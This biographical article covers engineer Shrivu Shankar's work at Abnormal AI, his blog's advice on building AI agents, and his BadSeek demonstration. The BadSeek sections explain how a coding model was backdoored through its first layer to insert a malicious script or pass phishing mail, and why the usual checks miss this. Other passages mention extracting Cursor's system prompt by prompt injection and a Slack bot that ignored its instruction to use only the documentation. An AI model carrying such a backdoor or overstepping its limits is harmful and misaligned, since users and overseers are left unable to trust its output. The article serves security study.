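# Shrivu Shankar: engineering career, the sshh.io blog and the BadSeek demonstration

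## Education and work at Abnormal AI

Shrivu Shankar is a machine learning engineer and Vice President of AI Strategy at Abnormal AI (formerly Abnormal Security), a company that sells software for detecting malicious email. People outside the company know him mostly from his blog, sshh.io, where he writes about large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In February 2025 he published *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) there, an account of BadSeek, a coding model with a hidden instruction. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared it as "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025). Shankar's *Everything Wrong with MCP* (2025) criticised the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. The blog also gives advice on building and using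 AI agents, models that work towards a goal by calling software tools. In November 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recommended Shankar's *How I Use Every Claude Code Feature* (2025), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent.

### Education and posts

The most detailed record of Shankar's career is Stackforce's *Shrivu Shankar*, a profile on a recruitment site that aggregates career data. It lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Texas at Austin, dated 2018 to 2022. Humantic AI's *Shrivu Shankar*, a profile on another aggregator, lists the same degree. The two sites may both have copied a profile that Shankar wrote, so their agreement is weak evidence that the degree is correct. Only Stackforce lists student research, some of it in computer vision, and several software internships before 2021.

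Shankar joined Abnormal AI as an intern in 2021 while still in college, according to *Meet Shrivu Shankar, VP of AI Strategy* (2025), a profile on the company's careers page dated 18 August 2025. The listing for *Building Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a talk Shankar gave to a community of machine learning practitioners in February 2025, lists Shankar as a staff engineer.

| Post at Abnormal | Dates on Stackforce | Support elsewhere |
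|---|---|---|
| Software engineer intern | May to December 2021 | Careers profile, "four years ago" in August 2025 |
| Machine learning engineer | April 2022 to September 2023 | None |
| Senior machine learning engineer | September 2023 to September 2024 | Undated company author page |
| Staff machine learning engineer | September 2024 to September 2025 | Talk listing, February 2025 |
| Vice President of AI Strategy | From September 2025 | Careers profile, August 2025 |

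The sources for the last row conflict, since Abnormal was already using the new title at least two weeks before the month Stackforce gives for its start. The gap matters little, but it is a reason to treat the other months as approximate.

Stackforce also heads its profile "CTO" (chief technology officer), almost certainly by mistake, since its own job list includes no such post and Abnormal AI's *Abhi Bagri* gives the title to someone else. A September 2026 copy of the company's author page, Abnormal AI's *Shrivu Shankar*, still lists him as a senior machine learning engineer, although he had been promoted twice since holding that title. An older version, Abnormal Security's *Shrivu Shankar*, has the same biography under the company's former name, so apparently someone updated only the name.

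Shankar's latest recorded post is vice president at Abnormal AI. Company staff biographies still listed the role in June 2026, and Shankar co-wrote a company article dated 4 May 2026. No known source reports a change since, though a move in autumn 2026 might not be public yet.

### What Abnormal sells

Evan Reiser and Sanjay Jeyakumar founded Abnormal in 2018 at the offices of the venture capital firm Greylock, which led its first large investment round. Its product connects to a customer's Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace account and assesses the risk of each email event. More than 3,200 organisations use it, according to *Abnormal AI*, an entry in an Australian government directory, though the figure presumably comes from the company.

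Abnormal's selling point is that it detects attacks by looking for unusual behaviour. A filter that looks for known malicious links or attachments would find nothing in a polite request, sent from a supplier's hijacked account, to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The context might give the message away, if the supplier doesn't normally write to this employee or the two have never discussed payments. Abnormal also uses older methods. Abnormal Security's *Innovating Email Protection*, a July 2024 article by a colleague of Shankar's, describes an engine that combines machine learning models with attack signatures, threat intelligence and hand-written rules. Each rule tests a combination of signals, which are facts the software has extracted about a message's content, sender, recipient, links, attachments and context.

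The article puts the number of signals per email in the thousands. A year later, in the August 2025 profile, Shankar spoke of tens of thousands and said that processing them all while still responding in real time was one of the company's biggest problems. Neither account defines "signal" precisely enough to show whether the number grew or was counted more loosely. Scale is also the main constraint in the two articles Shankar wrote for the company blog in 2023, because a large language model may assess an email well, but Abnormal could not afford to run one on every email.

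### Language models in email security

Shankar's *Detecting Email Attacks with Generative LLMs* (October 2023) explains how Abnormal used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, without running every one of the billions of messages it processed each day through the model. Analysts got a chat window in which GPT-4 could write database searches for similar messages, look up suspicious attributes or summarise an email's processing log. Abnormal also used the model to check the work of its main detection system. It prompted GPT-4 to act as a security analyst and label an email, and supplied labelled messages from a vector store, a database that retrieves texts by similarity of meaning. Shankar wrote that in some cases the labels were nearly as accurate as a trained person's, which made it practical to scan for attacks that the main system had missed and harmless mail that it had flagged.

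For high-volume detection, Abnormal used GPT-4 to generate synthetic examples and trained much smaller models on them. Engineers could then launch a detector for a new kind of attack without waiting for people to label real cases.

Two weeks later, in *How Abnormal Trains LLMs for Improved Detection and Greater Context* (2023), Shankar described fine-tuning as a cheaper alternative. This means taking a model that anyone can download, such as Mistral or Llama 2, and continuing its training on Abnormal's own labelled emails. Fine-tuning aligns the model's definitions of "attack", "spam" and "safe" with the company's. It also removes the need for the vector store and elaborate prompts, because the model has already learned from the examples in training.

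The technique was low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists largely of matrices, big tables of numbers by which it multiplies its input. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* (4,096 by 8, say) and *A* (8 by 4,096), so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. The two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as *W*.

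Shankar reported that in early internal experiments, fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers) matched GPT-4 at classifying email, although outsiders suspected GPT-4 had more than a trillion. The result is plausible, since a small model trained on thousands of in-house examples has an advantage on a narrow task over a general model that has seen only a handful. But the article gives no error rates, doesn't describe the test set, and was written partly to sell the product. Shankar also listed as a benefit that language models can give reasons for a verdict. He called those reasons "plausible", which is fairly accurate, because a model can write a sensible explanation that had no part in its decision.

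By August 2024, Abnormal was using the models to reply to customers' employees through AI Security Mailbox. Employees report suspicious emails to the product, which replies with a verdict and lets them ask follow-up questions. Shankar's colleague Kavikondala (2024), in *AI Security Mailbox*, presents it as a way to spare security teams hours of sorting. Such a product is hard to test because a question may have several good answers, so there is no answer key to score against. Shankar's *Testing GenAI Products* (2024) describes what Abnormal did instead.

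Before engineers change the prompt or the design, they test the new version on a varied collection of questions. A separate model grades the answers against a written rubric for helpfulness, factual accuracy, tone and adherence to product guidelines, and the engineers revisit the change if the scores drop. Other models test the new version by playing hostile or eccentric users. People then review a share of the answers and correct the rubric when they find a fault that the grading model missed. After release, the company collects customer complaints, anonymised samples and conversations flagged by another model, and adds the failures to the test collection. A weakness of this method is that one language model may miss the same faults as another. The human review is partly meant to catch these, but the article gives no figure for how often it does.

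Shankar argued that the only sure way to stop a model from leaking information is never to give it the information, so he did not rely on testing to keep data secret. Abnormal therefore let an agent see only data that its user could already see, required the user's explicit approval before the agent changed anything, and barred it from data sources outside Abnormal and the customer. Shankar concluded that a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that the model reads, could not send data to a third party. The reported email may come from an attacker, though, and could still distort the answer that an employee gets. Shankar evidently saw this risk, since the human testers also tried planting such instructions in the agent's data.

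### Nora and the move away from hand-written code

While helping to build these products, Shankar connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to Slack, the company's workplace chat service, as a side project. *Nora, Our First Agent Employee* (Abnormal AI and Shankar, 2026) reports that the May 2024 version of the bot, later named Nora, had no connection to company data and confidently recommended commands that contradicted the engineers' own manuals. The first use to catch on was turning chat threads into properly structured work tickets. Two years later, Nora was handling about 1,000 Slack requests a day and producing more than 200 pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review.

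Nora's access rules build on the 2024 rules but also loosen them. When Nora works for an employee, it can reach only what both the employee and Nora's own account have permission to reach. Even if the employee can open a private document, Nora cannot until someone shares it with Nora too. Scheduled jobs don't run on behalf of an employee, so they use Nora's own permissions, adjusted for the job. Some jobs also search the web, which the 2024 policy for agents would have ruled out. Abnormal AI and Shankar say that prompt injection remains unsolved, and they describe the design as a way to limit the damage.

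The same shift probably explains the best-known remark in the August 2025 profile. Shankar told Abnormal AI that over the previous three to four weeks "I haven't written a single line of code", yet he had shipped quite a few pull requests. Coding agents are probably the explanation, or at least a large part of it, though the profile attributes this to a natural move from coding into technical leadership. Shankar said in the same profile that the company was using AI for everything. In *How I Use Every Claude Code Feature*, he wrote that part of his team builds the rules and tooling for AI coding at Abnormal, where engineers were using several billion tokens a month to generate code. The profile is recruitment material and does not give the number or size of the changes.

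### Basic concepts

Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model works with. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁). The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and can run on a single good graphics card. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Shankar usually calls such models "open-source". A reader disputed this usage in the comments under Schneier's post, arguing that weights are more like machine code than source code. The objection matters in practice because people who download the weights can run and alter them, but can't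 read through them to learn how the model will behave.

Most applications put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the application's maker, before the user's message. The model receives it as tokens in the same sequence as the rest of its input. Editing the system prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, when an employee corrects Nora, the software adds the correction to the system prompt for that channel, so it is available the next time someone asks. The system prompt, the conversation and any documents must all fit within the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

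A tool is a function, such as a file search or a database query, that the model can call through the surrounding software. The model writes the tool's name and the details of the request, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. An agent is a model that repeats this cycle, choosing each step based on the last result, until it finishes the task or something stops it.

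A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model to appear only under conditions they choose. An email classifier with a backdoor might label every message correctly except those from one domain, which it always marks as safe. Tests on ordinary mail would not reveal it unless they happened to include that domain.

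## The blog's advice on building and using AI agents

Shankar describes sshh.io as a personal blog on AI, software engineering and cybersecurity. In June 2026, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, *Shrivu's Substack*, listed 28 posts over about three years, all free to read. That is about one post every five or six weeks, although the directory labels the blog weekly, and the latest post was then three months old. Recent subjects included how to read AI benchmarks and why Shankar was using Claude Code to build small apps that he would once have paid for. The entry gives no subscriber number. The counts beside the five latest posts, apparently likes, run from 15 to 22, so the regular audience is probably modest. Links from better-known writers such as Schneier and Willison presumably brought some posts many more readers.

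The blog's main advice on agents is in a three-part series, *Building Multi-Agent Systems*. Shankar revised it twice in just over a year, each time because newer models had made part of the previous design unnecessary.

### Splitting up an overloaded agent

Part 1 appeared in December 2024, and Shankar presented the same ideas in the February 2025 talk. He wanted to explain why models that did well on benchmarks often made disappointing products. The talk's example is a weather assistant. With one tool and a short prompt, it can easily compare the weather in two cities. A company that sells forecasts would also want a fixed answer format, rules for places with no data, an instruction not to recommend a rival's product, and dozens of tools for current conditions, forecasts and warnings. Shankar found that the more instructions he added, the more of them the model failed to follow. The long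 prompt was also hard for a team to maintain, since a change that fixed one fault could cause another elsewhere.

Shankar's remedy was to divide the work among subagents, each with its own context window and short instructions. Engineers can then test and fix one subagent without affecting the others. He compared this to a company in which a software engineer knows the code and an account executive knows the customer.

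Shankar proposed three ways to arrange subagents, which can be compared using a travel assistant as an example. In an assembly line, the subagents work in a fixed order. The first finds out where and when the customer wants to go, the second finds flights, the third finds a hotel, and the last writes the itinerary. This works well for customers who want a new trip, but it can't help someone who only wants to move a return flight, because it has no step for changing a booking. Shankar's own example of this problem was a website builder that can't repair an existing site.

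In a call-centre design, each request goes to one specialist assistant. At a travel company, for example, questions about flights go to the flight assistant and questions about rooms go to the hotel assistant. If the company starts selling cruises, its engineers add a cruise assistant. The design fails when someone asks for a flight that lands near a particular hotel, because neither assistant has both the flight and hotel information.

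A manager with workers can handle that request by getting the location from the hotel worker and suitable arrivals from the flight worker, then combining the two. It doesn't need information about which booking systems the workers use. But with enough workers, choosing which ones to use becomes complicated too, and the manager ends up as overloaded as the original agent. When this happened in Shankar's own systems, he turned the manager into a short assembly line with a separate planning stage and kept the workers.

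The host of the talk asked whether agents could create their own subagents. Shankar said that some systems did, but that this made strange answers harder to trace. When engineers define subagents by hand, they can see which one failed and fix it. He expected better models to delay the need to split up an agent, but not to remove it.

### Letting the model organise the work

In July 2025, Shankar wrote in *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 2)* that carefully planned workflows were already going out of date. Earlier models had tended to stick to their first plan whatever they found. Newer ones could recover when a tool failed, explore an unfamiliar system and change their plan. Fixed workflows now limited what they could do, so he advised giving the model a goal and the right information and letting it work out the steps.

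His best evidence came from an accident at work. Abnormal had a Slack bot, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose system prompt told it to answer questions using only a set of internal documentation pages. Shankar noticed it suggesting workarounds that were not in those pages and assumed it had made them up. When he replayed the request, he found the bot had searched the company's code, worked out how the feature behaved and given a correct answer.

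Shankar called this impressive and "somewhat spooky". The episode supports caution as much as it supports his advice about goals, since the bot ignored an explicit restriction and did no harm partly because it had access to so little. Shankar shared this concern, asking how comfortable people should be when more powerful agents choose their own methods. He thought articles about models as "insider threats" often exaggerated the models' motives, but accepted that a model with tools could do "some crazy stuff".

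Part 2 recommends three designs. The first, "lead-specialist", is a manager with workers who each handle one subject. A lead agent plans the trip and consults specialists in flights, hotels, car hire and weather. Shankar recommended it for systems with more than about 30 tools. It fails when one specialist's work depends on another's and the lead doesn't pass on the details. For instance, the car specialist might assume the wrong arrival time and book a car for the wrong day.

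In a "master-clone" design, the main agent delegates tasks to copies of itself. Each copy has the same tools and background information as the main agent, plus a description of its task. One copy might research the weather and possible destinations, another look for flights, hotels and cars to match, and a third book the finished itinerary. Copies aren't limited to one subject, so the same copy can handle both the car and the flight. However, every copy needs the background information for every subject. In a complicated application, this becomes expensive and the copies start to miss things.

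The remaining design, the scripting agent, has no fixed division of labour. Engineers give the agent a computer with files of flights, hotels and cars and access to a weather service. The agent then writes a program to find the best combination, runs it and corrects it. Shankar admitted that this might seem silly for tasks other than data analysis, but wrote that it felt less crazy the more he used Sonnet. The design's weaknesses were that engineers had to run a safe environment for the code and that many tasks don't translate well into a script.

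### An agent with its own computer

Six months later the scripting agent had become his standard design. In *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (January 2026), Shankar described a system with only three kinds of agent. A plan agent researches a problem just enough to write a plan, with pointers to the relevant files. An execution agent follows the plan, writes scripts and checks the results. Either can launch temporary task agents for parts of the job, such as processing one tenth of a dataset, and write their instructions on the spot. In the travel assistant, the execution agent might launch one task agent for each city on the route, so no one has to decide in advance to include a hotel specialist.

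The agents work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the software creates for the job and discards afterwards. There they can run commands and search, read and edit files. Engineers add small tools that each perform one operation, such as fetching a record, and that a script can combine. They also add "mount" tools, which copy outside data into the machine as files.

Shankar's main reason for the change was that scripts put less text into the agent's context window. If an agent looks up 50 bookings to find the cheapest using ordinary tool calls, all 50 results enter the window. If it writes a script to make the calls, it reads only the answer. Similarly, an agent looking for an error in a 500-megabyte log can search the file for the word "ERROR" and read just the matching lines. Scripts also make use of what the model learned in training. An in-house database that imitates a popular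 programming library needs little explanation, because the model has already learned the library.

He had also stopped writing a new harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) for each product. Instead, he wrapped a general one such as Claude Code, which he judged good enough for about 90% of uses. This left engineers mostly with "context engineering", or arranging files and guides so that the agent finds information when it needs it. On long jobs, the harness also has to keep the agent working toward its goals. One method is a to-do list that the agent keeps updating, which puts the remaining goals back at the end of the context window, the part the model attends to most.

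Shankar told readers that an agent more than six months old was probably "legacy code". He presented this as his own judgment from building agents, using other companies' products and talking to engineers in San Francisco. The series does not compare designs on the same tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better designs and how much from better models.

The new design brings back a risk that Abnormal's 2024 rules had avoided by keeping agents away from outside data sources. A virtual machine may hold sensitive data and have internet access, and Shankar called preventing leaks or accidental destruction "an unsolved problem". He was also unsure about the cost, since companies now pay for the machines and thousands of tool calls as well as the model. He wondered whether models would improve enough in another six months to make context engineering unnecessary.

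### Working with coding agents

Shankar's advice on coding makes the same shift from detailed instructions to background information. *How Cursor (AI IDE) Works*, from March 2025, explains a code editor that was then a leading AI coding tool. The basic recipe is to take an existing editor, add a chat window and a good model, and give the model tools to read files, write files and run commands. Shankar wrote that this would more or less work, but with frequent errors. Much of Cursor's reliability came from giving parts of the job to other models.

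When the main model edits a file, for example, it writes only the changed lines, with comments to show where they belong. A cheaper model then produces the full file. A linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes, examines the result and sends a report to the main model, which can then correct itself. Shankar compared this to a lazy senior engineer who writes snippets for an intern to put in place. Telling Cursor to stop deleting unrelated code often has no effect because the cheaper model makes that mistake and doesn't receive the instruction. He advised users to keep files under 500 lines because the cheaper model makes fewer errors on files of that size.

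Shankar used a prompt injection to extract the system prompt, the instructions that Cursor gives its main model. He found that the model sees only the names and descriptions of a user's project rules and has to request the full text of any that look relevant. He therefore recommended writing rules like encyclopedia articles about parts of the code, with descriptions that make clear when each one applies. A command such as "ask me questions before coding" could conflict with the built-in prompt. He saw a large collection of rules as a sign that the code itself was too confusing.

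*AI Can't Read Your Docs*, which Shankar published by November 2025, takes up that last point. Shankar argued that engineers whose agents get lost should change the software instead of writing more documentation, as they tend to do. For example, a deployment command that prints only "Success!" leaves the agent to guess what comes next. It could also print the deployment's ID and the exact commands for checking its status, reading its logs or undoing it. An error message should explain what went wrong, how to fix it and what to do afterwards. Shankar also advised keeping files that change together in the same folder, and modelling in-house tools on popular ones that the model already knows. He had come to prefer command-line programs to MCP for most developer tools.

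Shankar disclosed that he used Google's Gemini to write the post. He recorded a spoken lecture, used Gemini to turn it into a draft, and then went through several rounds of questions generated by Gemini and his own criticism of its text. This cut drafting time from about five hours to one.

### Why Shankar avoids custom subagents

Claude Code lets users define specialised subagents, and *How I Use Every Claude Code Feature* (November 2025) explains why they look attractive. Suppose a task needs *X* tokens of background, uses *Y* tokens of working material and produces an answer of *Z* tokens. Doing *N* such tasks takes up (*X* + *Y* + *Z*) × *N* tokens of the main agent's context window if it does them itself, but *Z* × *N* if subagents do them and return only their answers.

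Eight tasks, each with 3,000 tokens of instructions for running tests, 12,000 tokens of code and test output, and a 500-token answer, would take 15,500 × 8 = 124,000 tokens in the main window. With subagents, only the answers would take up space there, for a total of 500 × 8 = 4,000 tokens. According to Shankar's guide, a new session in Abnormal's code starts with about 20,000 of its 200,000 tokens already in use, so the eight tasks would fill 69% of the remaining space without subagents and about 2% with them. The formula slightly exaggerates the difference, because an agent working in the main window could read the test instructions once and reuse them, which would reduce its total to 103,000. Subagents also don't necessarily save money, since they still process the other 120,000 tokens in their own windows.

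Shankar accepted the arithmetic but still advised against custom subagents. If an engineer creates one for running Python tests, the main agent no longer has the details of how the tests work. It can't take them into account when it plans a change, and it has to call the subagent to find out how to check its own code. In the February talk, Shankar had presented hiding these details as an advantage because it kept the manager's job simple. He now thought the main agent was capable enough to need all the details. He also wanted the model to decide how to delegate work, whereas a custom subagent forces it to follow the engineer's choice.

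His alternative was the master-clone design from Part 2. The important information goes into one instruction file, and the main agent decides when to pass work to copies of itself. This keeps the main agent's context window just as clear, but it can use more tokens. If each copy starts with Abnormal's 20,000-token baseline, eight copies read 160,000 tokens before they start work. For very large jobs, such as renaming something throughout the code, Shankar preferred a plain script that starts many separate Claude sessions at once. He found this easier to control than an agent managing dozens of subagents.

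Willison called the guide useful and detailed, with tips for individuals and large teams. He especially agreed with the guide that MCP should have a narrower role, and had himself replaced most of his MCP use in coding with shell scripts.

### Checking agents' work at Abnormal

Shankar judged a coding agent by its final pull request and paid little attention to how the agent produced it, which made the checks around the agent very important. At Abnormal, the first check was CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session. Shankar's team kept the file to 13 kilobytes and limited the number of tokens for each tool. It covered only tools that at least 30% of engineers used, a threshold he admitted was arbitrary. The team added guidance where Claude had been making mistakes. They avoided prohibitions that offered no alternative, because an agent gets stuck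 when a forbidden option seems necessary.

An agent can ignore the file, so Abnormal used a script to enforce the most important rule, that code must pass every test before Claude commits it (records it in the project's history). The test program created a marker file only if every test passed. If the marker was missing, the script blocked the commit and Claude had to fix the code. Shankar chose not to block individual edits because interrupting an agent halfway through a plan tended to confuse it. An agent that can run commands could presumably create the marker itself, so the check is better at catching oversights than at stopping deliberate cheating.

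Abnormal also ran Claude Code on GitHub, where a Slack message, a work ticket or an automatic alert could start a change. Staff regularly reviewed the logs of these runs for common errors and used what they found to improve the instructions and tools. In one example command from Shankar, Claude receives five days of logs and is told to find where other sessions got stuck, fix the cause and submit a pull request. Any pull request initiated by AI needed two human approvals, which Shankar said was the rule "for now". He was still getting used to reviewing changes that came straight from a customer's request, without an employee having written the prompt.

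The commit check is only as good as the tests it relies on. In *AI Can't Read Your Docs*, Shankar had already warned that agents treat passing tests as a sign that they are done. He wanted agents to work through complete tasks as a user would and to produce logs, performance measurements and a screen recording of the new feature.

Abnormal had reached a similar view by July 2026. Abnormal AI's *Make Every PR Prove Itself*, on its engineering blog, reports that agents were requesting review for more than 200 pull requests a day and that passing the automatic checks revealed little about whether a change was safe. Two approvals for each pull request would mean over 400 human approvals a day. By then the company was making some use of AI reviewers and automatic approval for low-risk changes, so the 2025 rule may no longer apply to every change. Abnormal AI's *Want to Know How Our Engineering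 and Product Teams Build?* (2026), an August round-up, adds that agents had to supply evidence that a change worked before anyone could merge it. Shankar wrote neither article, but this requirement closely resembles his earlier proposal.

### What is left for people to do

Shankar's account of his job changed quickly over the same period. In March 2025 he gave a "vibes-based" estimate that Cursor wrote about 70% of his code, and said he hadn't expected to reach that point until 2027. By August he had gone weeks without writing any code. In *Taste Is Not a Moat*, from early 2026, he reported that the model was increasingly doing the system design too, because it was right more often than wrong.

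He had also begun to write about what this meant for companies. *Move Faster* argues that people are wrong to treat AI's speed as just a way to do more of the same work. *Speed changes what's worth doing*, a reader's notes on the post, dates it to 26 January 2026 and summarises its practical advice: when every fix takes little work, a team can choose problems by importance rather than effort.

Shankar believed that human taste in deciding what is important or good mattered, but he expected its advantage to shrink as models improved, contrary to a common view in the technology industry that it would last. He therefore advised people to put their judgment into a form that an AI system could use. In one method, the model shows someone pairs of options, asks which is better and why, and after 10 to 15 rounds writes a one-page summary of their preferences. In another, Shankar has AI attempt a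 task that he is also doing by hand and notes what bothers him about its version.

Shankar also uses subagents for this. He gives a task agent transcripts or written feedback from a colleague and asks it to review a draft as that person would. Its separate context window helps because the reviewer hasn't seen the conversation that produced the draft. He uses it to catch obvious problems before he asks the real colleague, and doesn't regard it as a replacement. One reader called the whole approach "grossly over-engineered" and argued that taste is a feeling that nobody can teach or write down. Shankar's methods don't require taste to be fully explainable, since a reviewer who can explain even some of their objections gives the model feedback it can use. His post includes no measurements of how much the results improve.

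## BadSeek, a coding model with a hidden instruction

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, many people feared the influence of the Chinese government and some wanted R1 banned. A common reply was that the model posed little risk because anyone could download the weights and run them offline. In *BadSeek*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Shankar wrote as sshh12 that he had seen a lot of people argue "if I can run it locally, nothing can go wrong". He trained the BadSeek model over a weekend to show what could still go wrong.

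### Three kinds of risk

Shankar sorted the risks of an untrusted model by their source. Infrastructure risk comes from the server. If an employee pastes a contract into DeepSeek's free website, the text goes to a machine outside the employer's control, and people feared it could reach the Chinese government. Self-hosting, or running the model on one's own machines, removes most of this risk because the text stays on those machines.

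Inference risk comes from the software and file formats needed to run the model. Many machine learning projects have stored weights in pickle, a Python format that can run code when opened, so a downloaded model could install ordinary malware. Self-hosting doesn't help, since it puts the malware on the user's own machine. Shankar wrote that such formats had made these attacks fairly common. A Hacker News reader objected that most published models now use safetensors, a safer format. Shankar agreed, but said he had recently used pickle for a few models.

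Embedded risk is in the weights themselves, so self-hosting doesn't remove it either. A company might moderate its forum with a downloaded model, running it on an isolated server with software it has checked line by line. The model could still approve every post containing a keyword chosen by whoever trained it.

Microsoft similarly distinguishes tampered code, for which malware scanning is a first line of defence, from poisoned weights, which need other methods. In early 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face marked all 15 files on BadSeek's download page (*badseek-v2*, by sshh12) as "Safe", including the weights. The files probably contained no malware, but the label did not cover what the model would write.

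### How BadSeek works

BadSeek is an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which receives numbers representing the text, adjusts them and passes them to the next. Shankar compared this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a phrase down a line. In BadSeek, he changed the first layer to distort the text in a way he chose, as if the first player had misheard the phrase.

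Shankar altered only the first layer of the original model, so that the later layers act as if the system prompt contained an extra instruction. The system prompt on the user's screen doesn't change. BadSeek has the same number of weights as the original and runs on the same software.

In the first demonstration, the hidden instruction was to include a backdoor for Shankar's domain, sshh.io, in web pages. If a developer asks for a login form, BadSeek writes the form and adds a line that loads a script from that domain. Each visitor's browser would then run whatever code the domain's owner put there, which could steal passwords.

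In the second demonstration, BadSeek checked emails for phishing and classified messages from Shankar's domain as safe, however malicious they were. Abnormal's products also classify emails as safe or malicious, and Shankar had written in 2023 about fine-tuning downloaded models for this task. A security company that started from a tampered model could unknowingly let through malicious emails from one sender. Shankar doesn't suggest in the post that this has happened to Abnormal or anyone else.

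Shankar reported that the backdoor took fewer than 100 example system prompts and 30 minutes of training on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. He found this very surprising. If the figures are right, one person with modest equipment could carry out this kind of attack, though getting other people to adopt the altered model would probably be harder than making it.

### How strong the evidence is

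Shankar described the backdoor as reliable. His Hacker News announcement, *BadSeek* (2025), added that the model behaved identically to the original "in all other cases". He supported both claims with examples, but gave no success rate and no benchmark scores comparing the two models.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 45 deliberately poisoned models misbehaved with and without their triggers, the phrases meant to activate their backdoors. Three copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, trained to write insecure code when they saw the trigger, did so about 88% of the time with it and about 15% of the time without it. There are no equivalent figures for BadSeek, so the reliability of its backdoor can't be compared with theirs.

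Hacker News readers got mixed results from the online demo. One entered the prompts from Shankar's post, including a spelling mistake, and saw no reference to sshh.io in the code. Another got the malicious script, but BadSeek's reply also described it as included "as per your requirement". The reader had not asked for it and found this suspicious.

That announcement makes sense given BadSeek's design, in which the later layers process the hidden instruction as part of the request. Asking the model to state its instructions can expose the backdoor for the same reason. Shankar acknowledged this weakness but didn't expect a more careful attacker's model to share it. He took the demo down on 8 March 2025 because of its running costs but left the code on GitHub.

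A benchmark comparison would also have shown whether the change did any wider damage. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with backdoors and found that simple methods often had side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models' accuracy ranged from about 7.5 points below to about 10 points above that of harmlessly fine-tuned models. Shankar changed only the first layer partly to preserve the model's other behaviour. That may have worked, but he published no measurements of it.

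BadSeek also doesn't show that DeepSeek R1, or any other released model, has a backdoor. Shankar wrote that nobody knew whether models like R1 had one. But in *Model Behavior*, an article on the technology site Hackster, Bild wrote that there was "no question" such hacks were already in circulation. A reader of Shankar's post made a similar claim and cited research by Anthropic, but Anthropic's researchers had planted the backdoors they studied.

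### Why Shankar doubted the usual checks

Comparing a model's weights with those of the original shows whether someone changed them, but the publisher can explain any changes as a small improvement or as rounding to make the file smaller. Shankar plotted the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one to show that it was unreadable. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare. Shankar's point was that the purpose of the changes was hard to work out, although Bild's article gives the impression that the changes themselves were nearly impossible to detect.

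Later evidence partly supports him. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied a weight comparison to two models with backdoors and one with harmless fine-tuning, and the comparison flagged all three. A comparison could still give a reason to investigate further. In BadSeek's case, it would show that the changes were confined to the first layer, which would be odd for an ordinary improvement.

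Shankar had two objections to relying on code review. Malicious code can do damage when a developer first runs it on their own computer or in a test environment, before anyone reviews it. It can also be much harder to spot than a link to a strange domain. His example was a package name with one wrong character, which could make the software install something else. On Hacker News he added that a popular setting in Cursor let the AI write code and run commands automatically, leaving even less time for a person to notice malicious code.

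Companies could also run many test prompts and search the answers for anything malicious. Shankar objected that a backdoor might appear only with a particular system prompt, so the model would behave normally until someone used it in the targeted application. Even if a test produced bad code, it would be hard to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake. A reader who advises companies on AI still recommended such tests, but acknowledged that someone has to think of each scenario before testing for it.

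Shankar also argued that visible reasoning would offer little protection. He thought it would be nearly as easy to build a version of R1 whose reasoning looked innocent but whose answer was malicious. He didn't build one to test this.

He ended the post with a scenario modelled on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. In it, the US National Security Agency works with a technology company or infiltrates Hugging Face to put a backdoor in a popular open-weight model. The backdoor activates only with certain system prompts, so most users never notice it. A foreign adversary then adopts the model for coding or for a military agent on a network cut off from the internet, and the backdoor sabotages a facility.

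Shankar wrote that an attack like this in the next few years "wouldn't be that crazy". The attacker in the scenario is an American agency, which reverses the fears about DeepSeek. Cutting off the network wouldn't help, because the hidden instruction comes in with the weights. But the attack would work only if the target chose the compromised model, used it with a matching system prompt and gave it enough access to do harm. Shankar offered no evidence that anyone had tried this.

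### Reception and Shankar's replies

The post spread quickly in February 2025, and its Hacker News thread had 439 points after a day. Schneier's mention of the post probably brought it to many security specialists, but it does little more than quote Shankar's opening sentence, so it is not an independent assessment.

Readers in both places compared BadSeek to "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that secretly adds a backdoor to what it compiles. It also adds the code that does this to new versions of itself, so inspecting the source code reveals nothing. One Hacker News reader thought BadSeek was worse, because Thompson's attack has a fairly straightforward remedy and a model is harder to inspect than any compiler.

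When another reader asked for a remedy, Shankar said he had no good answer and that at some point people have to trust the data and the provider. Others proposed publishing all the training data so that outsiders could rebuild a model and compare the result. A reader replied that this could cost millions and differences in hardware and software would probably prevent an exact match.

Some were less impressed by the novelty. One pointed to a 2010 paper on attackers who use their influence over a spam filter's training to get spam past it. That attack is close to BadSeek's phishing demonstration, so the general idea was at least 15 years old. Shankar contributed an example that was cheap to make, used a modern language model, and was available for people to try themselves.

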